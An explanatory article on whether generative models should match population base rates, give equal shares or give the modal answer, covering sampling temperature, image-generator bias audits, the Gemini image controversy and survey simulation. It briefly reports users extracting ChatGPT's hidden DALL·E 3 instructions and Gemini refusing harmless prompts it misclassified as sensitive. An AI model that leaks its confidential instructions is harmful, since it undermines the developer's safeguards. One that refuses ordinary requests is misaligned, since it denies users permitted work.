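# Should generative models reproduce population base rates, uniform outputs, or modal answers?

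## What a model decides when a prompt leaves details open

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or other material in response to a written prompt. Outputs usually contain details that the prompt didn't specify. A request for a picture of "a CEO" doesn't give the person's sex, race or age, but the picture has to show somebody. A request for the best way to reduce inequality doesn't say whose idea of "best" to use. The model fills the gap in both cases. The output distribution is how often each possible answer or attribute appears when many people send the same prompt. Researchers and developers disagree about what that distribution ought to be. It could match a real population, give every category an equal share, or contain only the most common answer. Some would rather show several answers at once or let the user choose.

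Researchers call a prompt that leaves details open underspecified. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested four image generators on a prompt for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, with no mention of race, and all four drew a white couple. One of them, Qwen-Image, drew the stereotype in 52% of its images for neutral prompts and the opposite of the stereotype in 5%. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives an example that doesn't involve people, "a wedding cake" that always comes out tall, tiered and white. Text models also repeat details. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a language model for many two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

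### One output and a thousand outputs

If a user asks for a picture of a doctor without specifying sex, a picture of a man is not a mistake. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Should Be Generated?* that "no single generation is an error", because an invented character has no true sex or race for the model to get wrong. An auditor can still judge the distribution over repeated runs, in which some kinds of people appear repeatedly and others never do.

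In their own test, they asked each of six language models 30 times to create a CEO in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Each of these women is a plausible chief executive, but the share of women matches neither the country's residents, 49.8% of whom are female, nor its actual chief executives, 33.0% of whom are. Whether the result is a failure of fairness or a success depends on what the share should have been, which can't be determined by counting outputs.

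The variation between runs comes from sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likely tokens. As *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains, the software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they add up to 1. Setting T to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, while higher values spread it more evenly. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

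The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Most then add preference training, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer, either through a learned score (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or directly from the comparisons (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Slocum and colleagues attribute much of the tendency toward mode collapse, in which nearly all outputs concentrate on one or a few answers, to preference training.

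### Three targets

Slocum and colleagues give a simple example, a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imaginary survey, 55% of people choose A, a higher minimum wage; 20% choose B, wider access to education and job training; 15% choose C, a universal basic income; and 10% choose D, lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. If a language model gets the same question many times, how often should it give each answer?

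Here p(i) is the share of the population that gives answer i, q(i) is the share of the model's outputs that give it, and K is the number of possible answers. A target is the distribution that someone thinks the outputs should have. Most of the debate is about three targets.

- Population matching sets q(i) = p(i). The model answers A in 55% of runs and D in 10%. Work on opinions knows this as distributional pluralism. In their survey of research on image generators, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, call it proportional representation.
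- Equal shares, or the uniform target, sets q(i) = 1/K. Each of the four answers appears in 25% of runs, whatever the survey found. Smith and colleagues' name for it is demographic parity.
- The modal target sets q(i) = 1 for the answer with the largest p(i) and 0 for every other answer. The model always says A.

Total variation distance is the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|, and equals the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Getting from the survey to equal shares requires moving 30 points from A, with 5 going to B, 10 to C and 15 to D. Getting to the mode requires moving the 45 points on B, C and D to A.

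| Target | A | B | C | D | Total variation distance from the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population matching | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Mode | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |

The last column measures distance from the population, so population matching scores 0 by construction, and a lower score does not necessarily mean a better approach. Someone who thinks equal shares are right would measure distance from equal shares instead, which puts the population at 0.30 and the mode at 0.75.

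In principle, adjusting the temperature can make a model meet any of the three targets. If a model replies with a single letter and matches the survey exactly at T = 1, its share of A rises to 81% at T = 0.5, and at T = 0 it always gives the modal answer, A. At T = 2 the share of A falls to 39% and the share of D rises to 17%. As the temperature rises further, all four answers approach 25%.

Adjusting the temperature works only if the model starts from the right probabilities and answers in one token. For longer answers, adjusting the probability of each token in turn is not the same as adjusting the probability of whole answers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) calls the first local annealing and the second global annealing. Global annealing tends to preserve coherence, but sampling from it exactly takes an infeasible amount of compute. Local annealing takes little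 compute and is what the temperature setting does, but it produces gibberish at high values. In Slocum and colleagues' doctor stories, a temperature of 1.4 already produced many strings that were not words.

More variety also does not necessarily mean a better match. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that raising the temperature of the open model OLMo to about 1.9 made its continuations as varied as the training text, but their distribution still differed from that of the text. For survey answers, however, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that higher temperatures brought model answers closer to the population's. They also produced more invalid responses, so the researchers chose a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise.

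Many callers can no longer change the temperature. Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error when a request sets a non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) update log, and the same can happen on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* posted a similar error message from gpt-5-mini, which accepted only a temperature of 1. For these models, the developer's default largely determines the output distribution unless the user changes the prompt.

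### A reference population is not yet a target

The group surveyed in the example is a reference population, meaning a real group (though imaginary here) whose shares provide a comparison. Each share is a base rate. A reference describes how things are, whereas a target is a claim about how outputs should be. Zheng and colleagues add a third term, comparator, for any distribution researchers measure outputs against. A comparator becomes a target only when someone adopts it as the standard for a stated use. Zheng and colleagues argue that this step needs a justification that most audits leave out.

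In their CEO example, the share of women could be compared with at least three figures: 33.0% among current chief executives, 49.8% among residents, and 50.0% under equal categories. The choice between the last two hardly matters for sex because they nearly coincide, but it matters a great deal for attributes with small minorities. Zheng and colleagues scored the same outputs for race, religion and sexual orientation against both the resident population and equal categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores for a given combination of place, role and attribute differed by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model.

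Smith and colleagues distinguish bias, a measured skew, from fairness, which requires a stated norm. By these definitions, much of the research presented as a study of fairness has measured bias. Their survey also describes a study that compared a model's output with its training set instead of a human population. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training set and about 10% of those the model generated. The model therefore amplified a skew, but the comparison does not show that 25% was the right figure.

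In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. They present the comparison as a way to examine the models, and warn that an exact match with US opinion may not be desirable.

The three targets also depend on the reference population to different degrees. Population matching copies its full distribution, while equal shares needs only a list of categories. The modal target uses only the most common answer, but that answer still depends on which population is chosen, so a dispute about whose opinions count also affects the modal target.

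### Measuring the gap

Computing a distance requires the model's own distribution. The simple way to get it is to run the prompt many times and count the answers, but the probabilities can also be read directly where the developer exposes them. Santurkar and colleagues did this for survey questions by taking the probabilities that a model gave to the answer letters and rescaling them to add up to 1. They left out refusals and compared those separately.

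Counting sampled answers overstates the distance from a uniform distribution when samples are small, because chance alone makes a sample look uneven. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) reports a total variation distance from uniform of 0.728 when calculated from 5,000 sampled answers and 0.708 when calculated from the model's probabilities. That error is small, but many audits use only 30 or 100 runs per prompt.

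Total variation is easy to read, but it takes no special notice of answers that vanish altogether. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does. It takes the average of the two distributions, m(i) = ½(p(i) + q(i)), and measures how far each of them diverges from that average:

JSD = ½ Σ p(i) log₂(p(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σ q(i) log₂(q(i)/m(i))

With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1. In the inequality example, equal shares scores 0.08 against the population and the mode scores 0.27. The mode is more than three times as far from the population as equal shares, up from one and a half times by total variation, because it drops B, C and D entirely. Some papers report the square root and call it a distance, which turns 0.08 into 0.28, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

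Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers. Many survey questions offer a scale, from "a great deal" through "a fair amount" down to "not at all". Suppose everyone in a survey says "a great deal", one model always says "a fair amount", and another always says "not at all". The total variation distance is 1 for both models, although the first is much closer to the survey. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move as well as how much of it moves. They number the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, find the smallest total movement (amount multiplied by distance) that turns one distribution into the other, and divide by the largest possible total. On a four-answer scale, the model one step away scores 0.33 and the model at the far end scores 1.

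The policies in the inequality question have no natural order, so the Wasserstein distance does not apply to them. If the same percentages belonged to a four-step scale from A to D, equal shares and the mode would have similar scores, 0.23 and 0.27. The choice of measure therefore partly determines how bad it looks to give everyone the majority answer.

### Four kinds of request

No target suits every prompt. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types and argue that whether variety is desirable depends on the type. Four broader kinds are enough for choosing a target.

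Questions of fact are the easiest case. Jain and colleagues give the example "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", where any variation in the answer is an error. If 55% of the public believed something false, it wouldn't make sense for a model to match the distribution of public beliefs or to give the most popular answer. But some factual requests have many correct answers. When asked to "Name one Spanish-speaking country", a model that always gives the same country is never wrong, so correctness alone doesn't determine how it should spread its answers.

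Questions of contested opinion, such as the one about inequality, have no correct answer. A model could reasonably aim for any of the three targets, lay out every reasonable view in one reply (Overton pluralism), or take up a perspective that the user names (steerable pluralism). In a related use, simulation, researchers ask a model to answer surveys in place of people. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o short descriptions of respondents and repeated each question 50 times. For 57% of the respondent-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. Each description listed only six traits, such as age, income and party, and so fit many people who disagree with one another, whereas one real person would presumably hold a fairly stable view and answer consistently.

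Unspecified attributes of invented people raise a different problem. A reply about inequality can set out four policies, but a portrait of a CEO shows one person, so any balance has to appear across outputs, where an individual user may never see it. The model is also distributing what Zheng and colleagues describe as the possibility of being shown in a role, rather than opinions. They hold that someone can depict a job accurately without reproducing the demographic make-up of the people who currently do it.

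Users supply the target distribution only when they explicitly ask for randomness, such as a coin flip or a number from 1 to 100. These requests ordinarily call for equal probabilities, and hardly anybody would argue for the modal answer, so they are a clean test of ability. Models often fail it. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of its "random" choices between 1 and 100 and called heads in 85% of coin flips. Told to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, it gave the first in all 200 calls, though it described the split correctly when asked for the whole distribution at once. Ansari compared 15 open models before and after they were trained to follow instructions and found that all 15 became less uniform. When one small Gemma model was asked for a number from 1 to 30, its distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966 after training, with practically all of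 its probability on 17. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 chose integers almost uniformly in English but collapsed completely in Chinese.

These failures also affect the other kinds of request, since a model that cannot produce a 70/30 split when instructed to will not reproduce a survey's 55/20/15/10 because a developer wants it to. The kinds also overlap more than the list suggests. A system needs different rules for a prompt for "a soldier", which leaves the person's race and sex open, and a prompt for a soldier in a particular army and year, which is partly a question of fact. Zheng and colleagues exempt historical reconstruction from their argument for that sort of reason.

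## The disputes over image generators since 2022

Public argument over output distributions began with image generators. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and the openly available Stable Diffusion reached millions of users in 2022, and researchers soon began counting who appeared when a prompt named only a job. Most compared their counts with US labor statistics.

### Audits against the US workforce

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with 2021 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. About 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of real ones in the US. Women are a slight majority of US flight attendants but made up all of the generated ones. The researchers call it stereotype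 amplification when a majority in the workforce becomes a near-total majority in the images. Amplification doesn't explain the results for cooks and chefs. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, yet most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. This reversal matches the difference in the two jobs' pay and prestige.

Bianchi and colleagues labeled these images automatically, using CLIP, the component of Stable Diffusion that relates text to pictures. They averaged CLIP's numerical representations of photographs of people who had stated their own race and sex, then assigned each generated face to the nearest average. The 99% figure therefore depends on part of the system being audited, and on a method that allowed only three racial categories.

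The paper also examines images of household objects. When a prompt asked for a front door without naming a place, 99% of the images were closer to the model's North American doors than to its Asian or African ones. Bianchi and colleagues object that most of the world's front doors are outside North America. They therefore compared images of household objects with the whole world, but images of jobs with the United States, where developers had assembled the training data.

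Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tested DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion and paid three crowd workers to label each image. They compared the results for 43 occupations with 2022 labor statistics. The share of women came within 5 percentage points of the workforce figure in 8 occupations for DALL·E 2 and 7 for Stable Diffusion. With only 50 images per prompt, even a generator that produced women at exactly the workforce rate would land outside the 5-point band about half the time for a half-female occupation. But chance alone can't account for a result as low as 8 out of 43.

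DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion both got the ranking of occupations by women's share roughly right, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between women's share of the images and their share of the workforce. But the shares themselves were wrong, and small groups were often missing. DALL·E 2 drew no Black people in 72% of the occupations. Naik and Nushi also warn that matching the labor statistics would not make a model fair, because the real distributions are biased and describe only one country.

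In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) studied generated pictures of workers in 146 occupations without labeling anyone's sex or race, since invented people have neither. They first generated pictures from 68 prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted them into 24 clusters of similar-looking images. They then checked which cluster each worker picture resembled most. The table gives the share of worker pictures assigned to clusters in which "woman" was the dominant gender word in the prompts, with occupations grouped into fifths by their actual share of women.

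| Occupations, by women's share of US workers | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images is close to their share of the workforce in jobs held mostly by men or mostly by women, but lower in jobs that men and women hold in similar numbers. In DALL·E 2's images, it is far below their share of the workforce in every row.

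Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass brought the subject to a wider audience in 2023 with a Bloomberg analysis of Stable Diffusion that also used US workforce figures for comparison. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) quotes their verdict that "the world according to Stable Diffusion is run by White male CEOs".

None of the three academic papers specifies how closely a generator's images would have to match the workforce to be acceptable. Smith and colleagues find the same gap in most of the research they surveyed. They call it "target fairness" when researchers name an ideal and measure the distance from it, and "threshold fairness" when researchers also state what distance counts as a failure, which few studies do.

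### Adding words to the user's prompt

OpenAI had changed DALL·E 2 before any of these audits appeared. In July 2022, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said it wanted images to reflect "the diversity of the world's population" more accurately. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique applied.

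That result doesn't show whether the images met the stated aim, because users could report more diversity under equal shares, population matching, or a distribution that nobody had planned. Taken literally, matching the world's population would make more than half of the firefighters Asian, but OpenAI published no shares to compare with that figure.

Some of the skew came from OpenAI's own safety work. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data created or amplified demographic biases, giving the prompt "a ceo" as an example. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes one cause. Women appear disproportionately in the sexual imagery that such filters remove, so a strict filter leaves fewer pictures of women in the training data.

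Evidence from outside OpenAI on the 2022 change is mixed. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E's images of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both sexes, but that other stereotypes remained. When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the system drew her listening to somebody else. Naik and Nushi found almost no women in DALL·E 2's images of chief executives. Of the three systems that Luccioni and colleagues tested, DALL·E 2 produced images that differed most from the makeup of the workforce. These last two teams used OpenAI's programming interface, where the company may not have applied the change. Luccioni and colleagues say they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts.

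OpenAI did not disclose how the technique worked, but many observers suspected that it added demographic words to prompts. With this method, software checks whether a prompt mentions a person without specifying their sex or race, adds a descriptor such as "female" or "Black", and sends the longer prompt to an unchanged image model. The rule for choosing descriptors, rather than the model's own associations with a word like "firefighter", then largely determines who appears in the images. A developer could insert "female" in half of the prompts for equal shares, in 33% of them to match the share of women among US chief executives, or at any other rate.

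The result also depends on whether the image model follows the prompt. Naik and Nushi found that 24% of Stable Diffusion's images for "a female police officer" showed men, and 60% of those for "a male administrative assistant" showed women. If a developer added "female" to half of all police prompts and "male" to the rest, and the model always produced men for "male", women would appear in only 38% of the pictures. Specifying one attribute can also skew another. When the researchers asked DALL·E 2 for female announcers, most of the women it generated looked East Asian.

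In October 2023, OpenAI openly described how it rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3. Users typed a request into ChatGPT, which wrote a more detailed prompt for the image model. According to the system card, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who appeared white, female and young without intervention, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe more varied people whenever a request left them unspecified. The company called this a conscious choice. It no longer said, as it had in 2022, that the aim was to reflect the world's population, and it conceded that the result might not match the demographics "of every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

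The system card also reports side effects in early versions, which sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. A second round of rewriting by another language model raised compliance with OpenAI's guidelines from 64.0 to as much as 77.1 on an internal score, but OpenAI launched without it, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

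Users soon got ChatGPT to reveal the instructions. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, reproduced a version that told it to state each person's descent and gender and to keep its choices "grounded in reality", explaining that people in an occupation should not all have the same gender or race. OpenAI had not officially confirmed the text, as The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* points out, but different accounts got the same wording. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* posted another version, which told the model to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability" and gave six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. The list appears to have contained a mistake, since "Caucasian" and "White" ordinarily mean the same thing. A model that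 drew evenly from those six would make a third of its people white and none of them East Asian.

ChatGPT applied the rule unevenly. When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024, ChatGPT expanded "a group of rich people" into a prompt for "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed some diversity. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger this instruction, because "rich people" alone did not produce it. All 20 images of "a successful person" appeared to show a young white man.

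### Gemini's images of people

Google released image generation in its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people at all (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). By the time Google paused the feature, critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke" (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

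On February 23, 2024, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, which attributes the failure to two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it misclassified as sensitive.

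The first fault was a failure to recognize which requests left a person's race open, since a request for a German soldier of the 1940s does not. The second was a failure to follow instructions. A user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, has already specified the person's race, so no choice of target would have fixed this fault. Raghavan defends showing a range of people when a prompt is open, but he doesn't say what shares Google wanted or which population they should come from.

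The scandal is weak evidence against equal shares or any other particular target, because population matching would have produced similar pictures if Google had applied today's world population to the German army of 1943. Baum and Villasenor, who criticize both the white "successful people" and the altered soldiers, want street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo to reflect the people typical of each city. Their standard is also population matching, but the reference population changes with the prompt.

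Baum and Villasenor report that Meta's image generator also drew criticism for racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees he hoped Gemini's image service would be in better shape when it returned, as Allyn (2024) reported for NPR.

### The "factuality tax"

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built a benchmark to measure how much prompting image generators for diversity reduces historical accuracy. It has 756 test cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each pairs a historical event with a group that took part in it, such as the Founding Fathers in the establishment of the United States. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders took part and which predominated. Two people checked 130 of the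 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for the faces of each group, first with a plain prompt and then with one of two additions. One was the phrase "from diverse gender / racial groups", and the other was a conditional clause to the effect that anyone could belong to the group regardless of gender or race. The program FairFace detected the faces in each image and sorted them into seven racial categories and two genders.

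Their main measure of accuracy, involved demographic accuracy, counts the categories that an image gets right, whether by including people who were there or by leaving out people who were not:

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly absent) / all possible groups

Suppose an image of the Founding Fathers contains white, Black and Middle Eastern faces, but the historical label is white only. The image correctly shows white people and omits four other groups, so it scores 5 out of 7, or 71%. A second measure, factual diversity divergence, takes the number of groups in the image, subtracts the number in the historical record and divides by the number possible. The result here is (3 − 1)/7, or 29 points too much diversity. A separate score covers the largest group, but these two measures ignore how many people of each race appear, so one Black delegate in a crowd affects them as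 much as ten would.

These are the results for race:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, plain | 64.9% | 19.0 points |
| DALL·E 3, "diverse groups" | 56.6% | 28.4 points |
| DALL·E 3, "irrespective of race" | 56.4% | 31.0 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2, plain | 63.7% | 21.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2, "diverse groups" | 58.6% | 28.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2, "irrespective of race" | 60.8% | 26.7 points |

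Adding diversity phrases to the prompt lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about 8 points and Stable Diffusion's by 3 to 5 points. With the plain prompt, both models were already wrong about more than a third of the racial groups and showed too many of them. Some of that excess may come from FairFace misreading faces, which would add groups that no viewer would see.

The loss in percentage points is a safer summary than the paper's more dramatic headline figure, an average increase of 181.66% in the divergence from real diversity levels. That figure is the mean of four relative increases for DALL·E 3. Excess racial diversity rose by 50% and 63%, while excess gender diversity rose by more than 300% under both phrases because it started at only 5.2 points. One of the two gender results may also be a mistake, since the published figures for DALL·E 3 under the "diverse groups" phrase are identical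 to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures.

Their remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, adds a step before the image model. GPT-4o first identifies who took part in the event, either from memory or from retrieved Wikipedia passages, and then writes a prompt that includes those facts. With retrieval, racial accuracy under the "irrespective of race" phrase rose from 56.4% to 69.5%, compared with 64.9% for the plain prompt, and excess diversity fell from 31.0 to 14.4 points. Prompting GPT-4o to "think step by step" was less reliable. For the Anglo-Siamese Treaty of 1909, its output stated that the negotiators were all men but still planned for a female diplomat because of the request for diversity.

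The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the retrieval step searches Wikipedia in the same way as the researchers did when they made the labels. The method was therefore tested against labels drawn from much the same source it used. The method also applies only where there is a historical record. Wan and colleagues did not test open prompts such as "a CEO", for which Wikipedia could not settle what the shares ought to be.

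### The US order on "woke AI"

The altered historical figures later became an argument in federal policy. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets conditions for the large language models federal agencies buy. Its opening section cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, and attributes the changes to the developer putting diversity ahead of accuracy. The order also condemns manipulating racial or sexual representation in outputs.

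The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on how agencies should write these principles into contracts and what documentation to get from vendors.

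Neither document specifies a target distribution. The accuracy principle covers the Founding Fathers, but a request for an unspecified CEO has no historical answer. Leaving a model's defaults alone, as the passage on manipulation could be read to require, would not match the population, because the defaults in the audits matched neither the workforce nor equal shares. There is also no obvious untouched default to return to, since OpenAI had already changed how often women appeared when it filtered DALL·E 2's training data for sex and violence.

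### Where the defaults stand now

After Gemini, researchers began testing for both kinds of error at once. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested nine image models on 60 prompts, with 100 images for each. Twenty of the prompts, such as "farmer", leave sex and race open. The other 40, such as "pope" and "samurai", fix one of them. The paper measures precision, which falls when a model shows groups that don't belong, and recall, which falls when it leaves out groups that could appear.

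Nearly all the models had high precision, but most had poor recall, including DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 3, the Flux models and every version of Stable Diffusion from 1.5 to 3.5. Adobe's Firefly, the exception, included the most groups and had the best combined score, but it also inserted people where they didn't belong more often than the others. Too little variety was thus the more common fault a year after the Gemini affair, although the public argument had been about too much. The benchmark is small, and its recall measure checks which groups appear without setting a share for each, so many different distributions can earn a high score.

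Friedrich and colleagues also tried to correct Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering images at random toward one sex or race improved variety but changed the sex or race of popes as well as CEOs. In another method, they used a language model, Llama 3, to determine which attributes each prompt left open and add suitable ones to the prompt. This method had the best precision and recall of all those they compared, which suggests that Google could have avoided its first fault without giving up variety.

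The bias also varies by attribute. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight openly available models, which were not the newest generators but were mostly successors to the Stable Diffusion tested in the first audits. All but the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were fairly balanced by sex when the prompt didn't specify it, but they still did poorly on racial diversity.

Language models now lean the opposite way from early image generators on at least one famous example, the gender of chief executives. DALL·E 2 drew almost no female CEOs in Naik and Nushi's audit, whereas most of the CEOs that Zheng and colleagues got from language models were women. In products where a language model writes the prompt for an image model, the gender of the CEO in the picture may depend on whether the language model specifies it or writes only "a CEO" and leaves it to the image model's default.

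## The case for matching the population

OpenAI in 2022 and most early auditors took a real population as the natural standard for generated people but gave little reason for it. Fuller arguments come from research on language models, which applies the standard to opinions and answers as well as faces. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define a model as distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. This definition does not require variety for its own sake. If 98% of a population gives the same answer, the model should give it in 98% of runs. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise note that concentrated outputs can be appropriate where people strongly agree.

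Sorensen and colleagues object to training models toward an average preference because it treats disagreement between people as noise. Santurkar and colleagues measured how closely models match public opinion only as a way to examine the models, but Sorensen and colleagues argue that developers may often want to make the match closer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds many audits of the gap between models and people, but few attempts to close it.

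### Truthfulness across many outputs

Someone who sees hundreds of generated pictures of engineers, all showing men, may form a false idea of who works in engineering, even though no single picture is false. Pictures that matched the workforce would not mislead in this way.

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) distinguish three standards in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*. A system is truthful when its output corresponds to facts about the world, and honest when its output reflects its own internal representations, which come from training data. Fairness depends on a norm and may conflict with the other two. Suppose 25% of the engineers in a training set are women and the model has learned that share. An honest generator would show 25% women, a truthful one would show the share among real engineers, and a fair one would show whatever share the norm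 requires.

Richter and colleagues credit these distinctions to Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, but the third term there is "undeluded", meaning that a system believes only true things, and fairness is a later addition. The definitions in *Truthful AI* are also about statements. A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true, but a portrait of a male engineer is not a statement about how many engineers are men.

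Evans and colleagues describe a broader kind of truthfulness that includes not using true statements to mislead. A skewed series of portraits comes close to misleading in this way. However, they set this standard aside as too vague to enforce and propose a narrower one that ignores how any particular listener reacts. The argument for matching the population therefore depends on the vaguer standard, and it is only as strong as the viewer's tendency to treat outputs as a sample of reality. A student who asks for fifty typical CEOs might well treat them that way, but somebody who needs one picture for a slide probably doesn't.

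### A standard that a model can fail

Sorensen and colleagues describe a model that matches its population as well calibrated to it. Anyone with a survey of that population and access to the model can check the match by computing the distance between the two distributions of answers, without judging whether the model's answers are good.

Equal shares can be tested just as easily, but the result depends on how the survey's writers divided up the answers. Suppose they had split the minimum-wage answer into three versions, chosen by 19%, 18% and 18% of people, without changing anyone's opinion. Equal shares would then give the minimum wage half of all outputs instead of a quarter. The modal answer would switch to education and job training, at 20%, although 55% of people would still want a higher minimum wage. Population matching would give the minimum wage 55% either way, because adding variants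 of one option doesn't change the probability of any other option. Brandt (2017) calls this property cloning-consistency in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting rules that use chance.

A model can score well overall and still make large errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of people in the first and 20% in the second favor option A. A model that answers A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second matches the combined population perfectly, with a total variation distance of 0, but its distance within each group is 0.6.

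The test also needs data on how often people would give each response, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that nobody has this data for many open-ended prompts. Even where a survey exists, its shares are estimates from a sample. A question like "What is the best way to reduce inequality?" can be tested only after a pollster has turned it into a list of options.

### Simulating surveys and societies

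Some applications only work if the model's answers match the population's. Sorensen and colleagues list simulated populations of interacting agents, pilot runs of surveys, survey design, and the study of the internet as a cultural artifact. A pollster who tries out the inequality question on a model wants to learn roughly how the public will split. A model that always gives the modal answer would predict unanimous support for a higher minimum wage, and one that gives the four answers equally often would predict a four-way tie. Both predictions would be wrong, even if either method were a good way to answer a citizen.

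*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) extends the argument to policy design, public communication and health guidance, where officials often need to know how opinion is divided. Its method starts from a population's demographic make-up, obtains an answer distribution for each of several perspectives, and combines the distributions within and across groups. It doesn't need survey answers for training.

Varied outputs do not necessarily match a population. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulating surveys, draws on 34,907 invented life stories. A language model inferred the characters' demographics, and according to the paper, the share of characters in each demographic group does not estimate that group's share of any real population.

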